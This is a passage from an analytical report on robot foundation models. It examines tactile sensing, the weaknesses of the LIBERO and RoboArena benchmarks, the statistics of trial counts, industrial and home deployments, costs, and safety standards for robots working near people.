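This evidence is limited because most teleoperators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so they demonstrate techniques that work by sight. A model trained on these demonstrations will look competent at tasks that people can do with numb fingers, but it will have few examples of other tasks. The low success rates of Gemini Robotics 2 with five-fingered hands fit Brooks's argument better, because screwing in a bulb and sealing a bag both depend on small forces at places that the fingers cover. But controlling 22 joints is difficult in any case, and DeepMind has not published a comparison with and without touch that would show whether the failures come from this difficulty or from a lack of touch.

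In direct comparisons, robots with a sense of touch do better at fitting parts together. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much better at inserting plugs when it was given force measurements. *ForceVLA* (2025) added a force sensor to a VLA based on π0, which raised average success on tasks with sustained contact by 23.2%. Success reached 80% on tasks such as inserting a plug. However, *RL Token* improved at similar insertions through practice. A robot that repeats one insertion for hours can learn which movements work without a detailed sense of touch, but it would have to practise again for a different kind of plug.

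Touch may also need less data than Brooks expects. In *Rotating without Seeing* (2023), Yin and colleagues covered a robot hand with simple sensors that register only whether something is touching them. They trained a controller entirely in simulation, and the physical hand then turned new objects without a camera. But turning an object is a narrow skill, and on-off contact is the easiest kind of touch to simulate, far easier than the way a thin plastic bag slides between two fingertips.

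Developers have started to build touch into commercial robots. Figure's humanoid has fingertip sensors that can register a force of 3 grams, and the company has shown it taking single pills out of a box and pushing a measured dose from a syringe. Hand-held grippers and gloves, which now record people's movements as they work, could also record touch. But touch readings depend on the sensor's shape and softness and change as its surface wears, so recordings from one hand may be of little use for another, whereas camera images vary much less between robots. Nobody has yet collected nearly as much touch data as video.

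## Whether robot tests measure general ability

Developers who test their own robot models usually choose the tasks, scenes and number of attempts. Other researchers have checked the scores by altering standard simulated tests and by comparing models on physical robots without knowing which model was running.

### Why models score above 90% on LIBERO

LIBERO is the simulated test that VLA developers report most often. A robot arm performs tabletop tasks in four suites, which focus on layout, objects, goals and long sequences of steps. Kadam and Parsa list several scores between 97% and 98.6%, and note that three models reached this level without pretraining on robot data. LIBERO can therefore no longer measure how much that pretraining helps.

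The test is easy to pass because it closely repeats the training examples. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test task normally has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice in the image, so a model can score well by replaying the demonstrated path for each scene.

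LIBERO-PRO tests whether models do this. It changes the objects' colour, texture, size or position, rewords the instruction, sets a different task or alters the surroundings. Moving the objects in the Goal suite cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to 0%, while π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials.

Individual failures suggest that the models memorized movements. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It also made the usual movement when the instruction was random letters. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction combined the two.

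### Seven changes in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, one at a time. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer model, ABot-M0, scored 80.0% across all 10,030 altered scenes without extra training. The table compares ABot-M0 with two of the earlier models.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
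| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | – |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | – |

Moving the camera lowers success rates so much because it changes where everything appears in the image, while the correct movement stays the same. A camera on the wrist helps, since it moves with the gripper. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of attempts after camera changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

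The good scores for changed wording are misleading. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to reach for the alphabet soup. If a scene always comes with the same instruction during training, a model can ignore the words without making more errors.

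A LIBERO score above 90% can therefore reflect memorization, but VLAs can handle altered scenes better than the models of 2025 did. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes a model that was also trained only on standard LIBERO and transferred well to the altered scenes. *ΔWAM* reports 96.2% for its world-action model when the robot starts in a different pose, but only 60.9% when the camera moves. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a network with only 56 million parameters that copes with several of the changes, which the paper attributes to how information from the VLM reaches the network. Its success rate still falls to 9.8% when the camera moves. This weakness matters in new places because a robot that drives around a kitchen views the table from a different angle at every stop.

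### Can a test show physical reasoning?

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current tests cannot verify physical reasoning in a VLA. They divide the model's job into two parts. It has to work out what the scene and the instruction mean, and then choose a movement that suits the objects' weight, friction and points of contact. A model has physical ability, in their sense, if it changes its movement when these properties change and the meaning stays the same. They argue that the field has relied on an untested assumption:

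π(a | s, p) ≈ π(a | s)

Here a is the movement, s the meaning and p the physical properties. The assumption is that a model that can identify an object also has enough information to handle it. Chen and colleagues see no basis for this assumption in the VLM's pretraining, which consists of still images and text. For example, a full carton and an empty one can look identical in a photograph.

In their view, success rates cannot show whether a model has general ability, since a robot may succeed through physical skill or because the test resembles its training data. It is also unclear which objects are new to a model, because an object missing from the robot data may be common in the web images. Standard tests contain no impossible instructions, so they cannot show whether robot training has damaged the VLM's ability to recognize them.

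Chen and colleagues want experiments that change one factor at a time. To test handling, researchers would keep the instruction and the type of object the same and vary the object's weight, surface or position. To test understanding, they would keep the physical scene the same and vary the words. A request for the heavier of two identical-looking cups would test both, because the tester could record separately whether the robot chose the right cup and whether it lifted it properly. LIBERO-Plus does not meet this demand, because its seven changes affect images, positions and wording, but not weight or friction.

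The premise about pretraining has a weakness, because VLAs also learn from robot demonstrations, which record what happens after each movement. An arm with springlike motors sags under a load, so its joint positions contain some information about weight, which a model could learn to respond to. Chen and colleagues accept that suitable tests are possible, so they object to current practice and not to VLAs as such.

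Someone buying a robot mainly needs to know whether it can handle a heavy carton, not why it succeeds or fails. Enough trials with varied weights, surfaces and objects would show whether it can. But existing tests seldom vary these properties deliberately, so the criticism of them is still valid.

### What ten attempts can show

In the ScaleVLA charger test, Yu and colleagues recorded 9 successes in 10 attempts with the largest backbone and 4 in 10 with a small one. If the two models were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 5.7% by Fisher's exact test, just above the conventional limit of 5%. With the same success rates over 20 attempts each, the probability would be only about 0.2%.

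Smaller differences take many more attempts to detect. If one robot succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, a tester needs roughly 200 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Robot studies usually include 20 to 30 attempts, according to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026).

Showing that a robot hardly ever fails takes even longer. If a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of n attempts without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about n = 3,000. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At five minutes each, this takes 250 hours. If the robot fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 attempts in total. The result also applies only to similar conditions, so 3,000 successes in one kitchen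 are only weak evidence of how reliable the robot would be in another.

Selective reporting makes small samples more misleading. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of succeeding on any attempt, and tests each version ten times. There is an 85% chance that at least one version will succeed seven or more times. A developer who publishes only the best score will probably overstate that version's ability, unless a new set of attempts confirms the score.

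Published videos are good evidence that a robot can do something at least once, but they involve the same kind of selection, often without any count of the attempts. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The company also chooses the task and the room, and can cut or speed up the footage. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call demonstrations by leading robotics companies compelling, but say that establishing reliability in real conditions remains a fundamental challenge.

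### Blind comparisons on physical robots

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared test at seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. A central server picks two models at random and hides their names so that evaluators can't favour a well-known model. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both models from the same starting arrangement, then scores their progress from 0 to 100 and records which did better. Because each comparison takes place in one scene, the universities don't have to reproduce each other's scenes.

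The basic method for turning these preferences into a ranking gives each model a strength, a or b, that fits the results as well as possible:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If model A's strength is 1 higher than its opponent's, A should win about 73% of the time. The formula can also compare two models that were never tested against each other, through the opponents they share. Atreya and colleagues' version also includes task difficulty.

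To check RoboArena's rankings from 612 blind comparisons, evaluators also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. RoboArena's rankings matched this full ranking better than those from an earlier fixed test did. That test came from a paper by some of the models' developers and had 17 tasks and 44 attempts per model. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full ranking used the same tasks. The results still supported the developers' earlier finding that compressed movement tokens work better than simple bins.

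Badithela and colleagues reanalysed RoboArena data with a method that keeps the chance of any wrong ranking below 10%. The best model averaged only 45.9% progress. After 5,106 attempts, the top five of the seven models were still statistically indistinguishable. RoboArena's leaderboard formula nevertheless ranked all seven, and the models in second to fifth place changed positions as the data grew from 2,450 attempts to 5,106. They also warn that ordinary statistical tests produce more false findings if evaluators can stop whenever they like, for example when one model is ahead.

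In September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. They compared five VLAs and three general-purpose models on tasks that the evaluators made up from whatever was available. In six categories of task, no model succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

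These rates are far below what developers report. Physical Intelligence, for example, found that π0.5 completed 83% of the steps in cleaning tasks in unfamiliar homes. But the company counted steps and used its own robots and chores, while Nguyen and colleagues counted complete tasks and used versions of the VLAs trained on public data for other arms.

A second part of the study shows how much preparation matters. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks at the test sites and trained all five VLAs on them. On the Franka arm, π0.5, which had ranked last among the VLAs without this preparation, came first and succeeded in 84% of attempts. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, none of the five VLAs completed a task in 125 attempts each, even with this preparation.

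General-purpose models did well in the unprepared comparisons. They made more progress than the VLA in 394 of 901 direct contests and less in 265, with 242 ties. Blinding may have worked less well here, since long pauses between movements can reveal that a model is general-purpose. MolmoAct2 led the VLAs in all six categories, but several of the study's authors helped develop it, and two of the three types of arm used its training data. The ranking also depended on the robot. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into random halves, both halves gave the same order for about 85% of model pairs on two types of arm, but only 59% on the cheap SO-101, where chance would give 50%.

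Automation can supply more attempts. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM trained on about 1,000 images to judge success, and a robot model trained on about 100 demonstrations to put the objects back. One station made about 850 attempts in 24 hours and needed human help three times. At that rate, 3,000 attempts would take less than four days, though they would all cover one or two tasks in the same scene. Across six models and five tasks, AutoEval's scores had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from tests run by people. The equipment can also affect the scores. After about eight hours the arm's motors overheated and success declined, so the researchers now pause the tests for 20 minutes every six hours.

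### How well simulation predicts real results

Researchers usually check a simulator by measuring the correlation between simulated and real scores, where 1 means a perfect linear relation. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 across eight models for a simulator that generates video of each movement's expected result. Repeating the RoboArena comparison in this simulator took only 100 hours on one data-centre processor. *RoboLab* (2026) reports the same ranking of models as RoboArena, but for only four models, and a random ranking would match one time in 24. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate.

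One very weak model can produce a high correlation between simulated and real results. Suppose four models succeed 40%, 42%, 44% and 46% of the time in reality, and 42%, 46%, 40% and 44% in simulation. The correlation is zero. If a fifth model scores 5% in both, the correlation for all five is 0.98, although the simulated scores still don't help rank the four better models. Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between another video simulator's results and real results for six RoboArena models, which did not include the weakest one. After they trained a simulator on recordings of robot play, the correlation on a towel-folding task was 0.89.

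Simulators can also be less accurate for some models than for others. In SIMPLER, a simulator built to copy real test scenes, an open version of π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink, but it often succeeded on the physical robot. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that its simulated copies of real scenes ranked models accurately, but does not recommend them as a full replacement for real tests. *RoboColiseum* (2026), which compares real and simulated scores for 22 combinations of robot and task, warns that strong feedback can hide errors in the simulated physics. A controller that keeps correcting the arm's position can follow the right path even if the simulated arm has the wrong weight.

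A model's error in predicting recorded movements is the easiest measure to obtain, but it is a poor way to choose between models. Both *PolaRiS* and Zhou, Atreya and colleagues found that it did not reliably indicate success on physical robots. It works better for comparing models that differ only in the amount of training data, as in NVIDIA's experiments with human video.

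## Robots in factories, homes and on roads

Robots run by large models now work in car plants, warehouses and laundromats, mostly in small numbers and on one job at a time. An outsider judging such a deployment needs to know the task, the number of robots, the hours they worked, their speed compared with people's and how often someone had to help them. Companies seldom publish more than two or three of these facts.

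### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids did kitting, which meant picking metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and putting them into containers in the order the line would need them. The Gemini Robotics ER model kept track of the sequence, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

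The robots succeeded 96% of the time. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people had to help. Google also published no comparison with human workers.

The 96% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If it stands for 24 successes in 25, the true rate could plausibly be between 80% and 99.9%, but for 960 in 1,000 the range is about 95% to 97%. The meaning also depends on what counted as a success. If a container held ten brackets, a 96% success rate per bracket would leave only about two-thirds of the containers completely right, while a 96% rate per container would require the robot to place each bracket correctly 99.6% of the time.

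Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training improved the model's performance considerably, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). A few weeks is quick for a factory, which may keep the same job for years. In DeepMind's laboratory, however, the same model folded trousers in only 40% of attempts.

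### From 96% to a full shift

Many car plants finish about one car a minute, so a robot that supplies the line may have to complete 60 cycles an hour. The table shows what different success rates mean at that pace, assuming failures are independent.

| Success per cycle | Ten in a row | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 2.4 | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
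| 99.9% | 99% | 0.06 | 17 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.006 | 167 hours |

At a 96% success rate, someone would have to deal with about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9%, there would be about one failure every two shifts, which a worker with other duties could handle. That is a fortyfold reduction in failures, although the difference looks small in a chart of success rates.

A robot can close part of this gap by checking its own work. Suppose it notices 90% of its failures and tries again, with the same 96% chance of success. The overall success rate becomes 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.96, or about 99.5%, which is one failure every three hours. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining failures are ones the robot never noticed, so at that point better detection helps more than a better grasp.

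Unnoticed failures also tend to be more disruptive. A robot that drops a bracket back into the bin loses a few seconds, but if it picks the wrong bracket and places it correctly, that bracket may reach the assembly line and hold up the next car.

### Figure's two jobs at BMW

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has the longest public history with a humanoid of this kind. BMW Group first tested Figure 02 there in 2024, then said that no Figure robots remained at the plant and that it had no definite timetable for bringing them back. They returned in 2025. According to BMWBlog, Figure 02 then spent 11 months in the body shop, inserting sheet-metal parts for welding, and helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3s.

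The robot loaded only three parts per car, or about 90,000 in all. Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*, an analysis of the company, describes daily ten-hour shifts over the 11 months. Shifts of that length every weekday would add up to about 2,400 hours, but Figure put the total running time at about 1,250, so the robot can't have worked full shifts throughout. Over those 1,250 hours, it averaged 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every two and a half minutes, compared with Figure's target of a set every 84 seconds. Waiting for the line may explain some of the difference.

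Ulrich Wieland, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, called this run a "pilot", according to The Robot Report, though it was unusually long for one. Repeating one job for months shows whether motors, cables and software last, which no laboratory trial of 25 attempts can do.

In 2026 the newer Figure 03 began a harder job at the same plant. According to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, it picks unsorted components out of large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the line needs. It then pulls the trolley away. The task is close to Apollo's at Mercedes-Benz, but it also involves walking. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a first demonstration. Humanoid.guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for parts sequencing in US* notes that BMW's announcement leaves out the number of robots, their running time and how much they do autonomously.

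BMW's Wieland told the New York Times in August that the robots are "still slower than humans" but improving quickly. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) repeats the remark and cites Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Car plants already use many machines, and simpler machines than humanoids can do many of the repetitive jobs that remain.

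General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and Renault has introduced one without a head. A controller that works only on full humanoids would be of little use to these carmakers, which is a commercial reason to want a model that can control robots with different bodies.

### Packing orders and folding laundry

The clearest examples of paid work come from two small companies, Ultra and Weave, whose accounts appear in Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026). Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses across the United States, and Weave's fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. Each company further trained Physical Intelligence's π0.6, a predecessor of π0.7, on its own task.

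Ultra shows a robot packing orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If this is a share of time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's chart shows the robots' output as somewhere between 125 and 175 items an hour, or one every 20 to 30 seconds, but has no figure for human packers. Ultra says its fleet earns revenue and is growing towards hundreds of robots, but doesn't state the current number.

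Weave's remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. Interventions per load fell by half, and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%, after Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's pretraining. Ultra's output rose in the same way. Paid work can therefore produce useful training data, as Goldberg hopes, and the data goes into one model that several companies share. However, both jobs are narrow, and Weave's recordings helped with Weave's own laundry.

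| Robot and job | Number of robots | Hours | Speed | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2: sorting brackets | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Figure 02: loading sheet metal | Undisclosed | About 1,250 | About 72 parts an hour | Undisclosed |
| Figure 03: sorting car parts | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Slower than people | Undisclosed |
| Ultra: packing orders | Undisclosed | At least one full shift | 125–175 items an hour | 3.6% of one shift |
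| Weave: folding laundry | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Remote staff, rate undisclosed |

Remote help makes imperfect robots usable if one person can look after many of them. If each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, one person could help 27 if their requests never overlapped. But with ten robots, at least two would need help at once about 5% of the time, and with 20 robots about 16% of the time, so some would have to wait. Those percentages assume that robots get into trouble independently, which fails when, for example, a new type of packaging confuses all of them at once.

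### Robots shipped and robots at work

Shipment figures for humanoids are much larger than these deployments suggest. The market researcher Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Its estimates for the three largest suppliers, all Chinese, were 5,168 for AgiBot, 4,200 for Unitree and 1,000 for UBTech. Unitree itself claimed more than 5,500. Omdia's total is only about 2% of the more than 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed that year.

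Shipped robots aren't necessarily used for productive work. Research and education have been the largest market for Unitree's humanoids, so many of them serve as test equipment, like the G1 robots in the experiments with GPT-6 Astra. Others perform at shows or greet visitors. These sales provide almost no evidence about whether a robot can replace an hour of human work.

UBTech aims more directly at factories and has given a rare productivity figure. In January 2026 one of its executives told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 humanoid was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. At 40%, a factory would need two and a half robots to match one worker over an eight-hour shift, though a single robot working around the clock would do slightly more than the worker does in that shift.

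Tesla has ambitious plans for its Optimus humanoid robot but has disclosed little work done by it. Carscoops reports that the company stopped building two car models at part of its California factory to make room for Optimus production. Yet Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that the robot was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way. He said it was there mainly to learn.

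Apptronik has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin, Texas, where Apollo 2 robots collect training data, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*. The robots are in daily use, but no customer pays for their work. Figure's plant can build up to 12,000 robots a year, but this capacity is not evidence of demand either.

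Announced orders can also be conditional. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO and Apptronik intend to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into warehouses over four years. The two companies, which have worked together since 2024, will start expanded trials of jobs such as picking, packing and moving cases in 2027, and the first deployment is due in North America late that year. The larger rollout depends on whether the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety.

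GXO will pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them, which leaves more of the risk with Apptronik. The targets may have to be demanding, because 1,000 robots each completing 60 cycles an hour with a 99.9% success rate would still produce an average of one failure a minute.

### Remote operators in the home

The Norwegian-American company 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. It planned the first deliveries for 2026. NEO can do some chores on its own. For others, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely, which also supplies training data.

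When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried NEO before the launch, an employee controlled everything it did. Even so, the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, many times longer than a person would take by hand. Her test is a useful baseline for the hardware, but it isn't evidence of how well NEO's model worked a year later.

Videos of robots at work rarely show whether a person is controlling them. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people controlled them remotely. This matters to buyers mostly because of cost. A robot saves a great deal of labour if an operator steps in for only a few minutes a day, but none if it needs a full-time operator, although that work may move to a country with lower wages.

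This is harder to achieve in homes than in warehouses. Ultra's remote staff see the same workstation all day, whereas a home robot's operator sees a different kitchen on each call, as well as people's private rooms. 1X lets owners blur people in the video and mark areas that the robot may not enter. A home also has no line manager to notice when the robot has stopped working.

### Robotaxis as a precedent

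Robotaxis have the longest record of learned control around people. Waymo, which started as a Google project in 2009, drove a blind man alone through Austin in 2015 in a car with no steering wheel. It began a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with safety drivers, and opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, five years after the Austin drive. San Francisco followed in 2024. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

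Tesla moved faster but on a smaller scale. Its robotaxi service in Austin started in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. Seven months later, it began to offer some rides without one.

Large models came late to driverless cars. In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo trained a version of Google's Gemini to turn camera images into a planned path for the car, written as text. They acknowledged that the model could process only a few frames at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors and needed a lot of computation. A year later Waymo described a design similar to that of today's layered robots. A fast network combines the sensor data, and a slower VLM based on Gemini interprets unusual scenes. The car itself runs smaller networks trained to imitate these large ones, and a separate program checks each planned path before the car follows it. However, Waymo built most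 of its record with detailed maps and smaller networks made for driving.

Nvidia has gone further towards a single model. Its Alpamayo 1 is a 10-billion-parameter VLA for driving that writes out its reasoning about unfamiliar situations. *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz planned to bring the technology to public roads in early 2026. Drivers still have to supervise those cars, so the cars provide less evidence about autonomy than robotaxis do.

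Waymo reported that its driverless cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries in 127 million miles, up to September 2025, than it would expect from human drivers in the same places. The cars also need little remote help. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 people worldwide were on duty at any time to assist some 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. These workers respond to requests from the cars but do not steer them.

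Robots that rely on remote staff can get stuck when too many ask for help at once. This happened to Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars can cross a junction with dead traffic lights, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe. So many asked at once that answers came late, and cars blocked junctions. A fleet of warehouse robots would face the same problem if a change of packaging made many of them ask for help together, though a stopped packing arm would obstruct fewer people.

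If home robots followed Waymo's timetable, starting from π0.5's trials in unfamiliar homes in April 2025, a public service in one area would begin in 2030. Their pace may well differ, because Waymo had to develop much of its technology before large pretrained models existed. Waymo also needed extreme reliability from the first day because a car that fails can kill someone, whereas a robot that folds towels can go on sale while it still makes mistakes.

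Other differences make the task harder for robots than for cars. A car needs only a few commands, for steering, braking and acceleration, while Apollo 2 has 22 independent movements in each hand. Housework requires a robot to handle objects, whereas a car only has to avoid hitting them. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, which homes lack, and Waymo maps each city before it opens there. A car in difficulty can usually slow down and stop, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-step falls over.

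### Hands, batteries and computers

Robots also face hardware problems that better software cannot solve. Hands are the hardest part of the body to build because they need many small motors, gears and cables in a narrow space, and they take most of the impacts. Figure found that the forearm, which holds much of the machinery for the wrist, failed more often than any other hardware on its robots at BMW, and it redesigned the wiring for Figure 03. Musk has said that the hand and forearm account for most of the engineering difficulty of Optimus.

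A robot hand with many joints breaks down often even if each joint is durable. Suppose the motors in Apollo 2's hands last 20,000 hours on average, which is five years of two-shift work. The hands have 44 motors, one for each movement, so one would fail about every 455 hours, or every six weeks. A two-fingered gripper with a single motor would run for years. Reliability is therefore a second reason, besides better success rates, to choose a gripper for a simple job.

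Batteries limit how long robots can work without stopping. The previous Apollo ran for four hours on one battery, according to Monitor, and Apptronik has not published figures for the new one. Figure says the 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery in its Figure 03 lasts five hours. It charges through the robot's feet at about 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least about 70 minutes and the robot can work at most about 80% of the time. UBTech's Walker S2 instead swaps its own battery in three minutes.

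The same battery has to power the computer. Figure 03 uses about 460 watts on average if it runs for five hours. A single data-centre processor can draw 700 watts, and adding one would cut the running time to about two hours. This is one reason the largest models run on computers outside the robot. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models to other companies through a service that runs them in the cloud. A humanoid still needs enough computing power on board to keep its balance if the connection fails.

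### The cost of an hour's work

Prices vary widely, and companies often don't publish them. Unitree's G1 cost about $16,000 at its launch in 2024, but the basic version has no working fingers. NEO costs $20,000. Apptronik has not announced a price for Apollo 2.

A robot's purchase price matters less than the number of useful hours it works. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts three years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year. Each hour costs about $11 if it works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, and about $22 if it works one. If the robot is half as fast as a person, the cost of doing what a person does in an hour is twice as high, at about $22 with two shifts and $43 with one. Remote help adds little if one person serves many robots, but a helper paid $25 an hour who looks after only two adds $12.50 to each robot hour, which is more than the $11 hourly cost of the robot itself on two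 shifts.

Speed and independence therefore affect the cost as much as cheaper manufacturing does. They also explain why the first paid jobs are in places that run for long hours and repeat the same task. A household might use a robot for an hour or two a day. At two hours a day over three years, a $20,000 robot costs about $9 an hour before any repairs. That would be reasonable for housework at human speed, but expensive if the robot took five minutes to load three dishes into a dishwasher.

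## Tests and rules for safety around people

Factories can fence robots off from workers, but a general controller in a home would have to work within reach of people, including small children. A text model's good test results don't show that such a controller can do this safely. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot has time to reconsider, but a robot's arm can reach a person a fraction of a second after the command, too soon for anyone to stop it.

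Whether an instruction is safe also depends on the situation. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the website of a set of robot safety tests, gives two examples, a box that is too heavy to lift and hot coffee that a robot should not hand to a child. A filter that checks only the words of a request would let the robot pass the coffee even when a child is reaching for it.

### When stopping is dangerous

An arm bolted to a bench is fairly easy to stop, because brakes lock its joints when the power goes off. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 stops the machine and then cuts the power, while category 2 stops it and leaves the power on.

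For a humanoid, a category 0 stop usually means a fall. If the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram robot drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 5.6 metres. A category 2 stop keeps the robot upright, but only while its balance controller, sensors and battery work, and a failure in one of these may be the reason for the stop. The robot could crouch or sit down before it switches off, but that takes time and clear floor space.

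### Layers of protection

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's physical, semantic and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it passes through every slice.

Physical safety is the oldest layer. It includes preventing collisions, limiting force and, as Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* points out, keeping mobile robots stable. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, suggests a maximum of 140 newtons when a robot presses on a hand and 65 newtons (about the weight of 6.6 kilograms) when it presses on the face. These limits assume a blunt surface, so they don't make a robot safe if it is holding a knife.

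A robot can also slow down or stop before it touches anyone. The distance it needs is roughly

S = v₁(T₁ + T₂) + v₂T₁ + B

Here v₁ is the person's speed, v₂ the robot's speed, T₁ the system's reaction time, T₂ the robot's braking time and B its braking distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that moves at 0.5 metres a second and brakes in 0.3 seconds over 7.5 centimetres. With a laser scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot has to start reacting when the person is about 0.8 metres away. With a model that takes one second, the distance is 2.7 metres. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 10.1 seconds per call, which increases the distance to 22 metres, longer than most homes.

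The planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 can also stop a robot for people. Hansen and Xu report that it halted a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume work only once the area was clear. Parada calls such a stop a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people. But Google DeepMind states that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety-rated stop has to work even when a component fails, which engineers usually achieve with two independent circuits that check each other. ER 2's stop can therefore supplement a certified scanner but not replace it.

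The semantic layer is the model's own ability to judge what an action would lead to and refuse if it would be unsafe. The operational layer covers how people use the robot, including staff training, emergency buttons and limits on where it may work. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for the model of that name, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work in healthcare, transport or any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this would exclude much housework, since a robot carrying boiling water could foreseeably scald someone.

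### The ASIMOV tests

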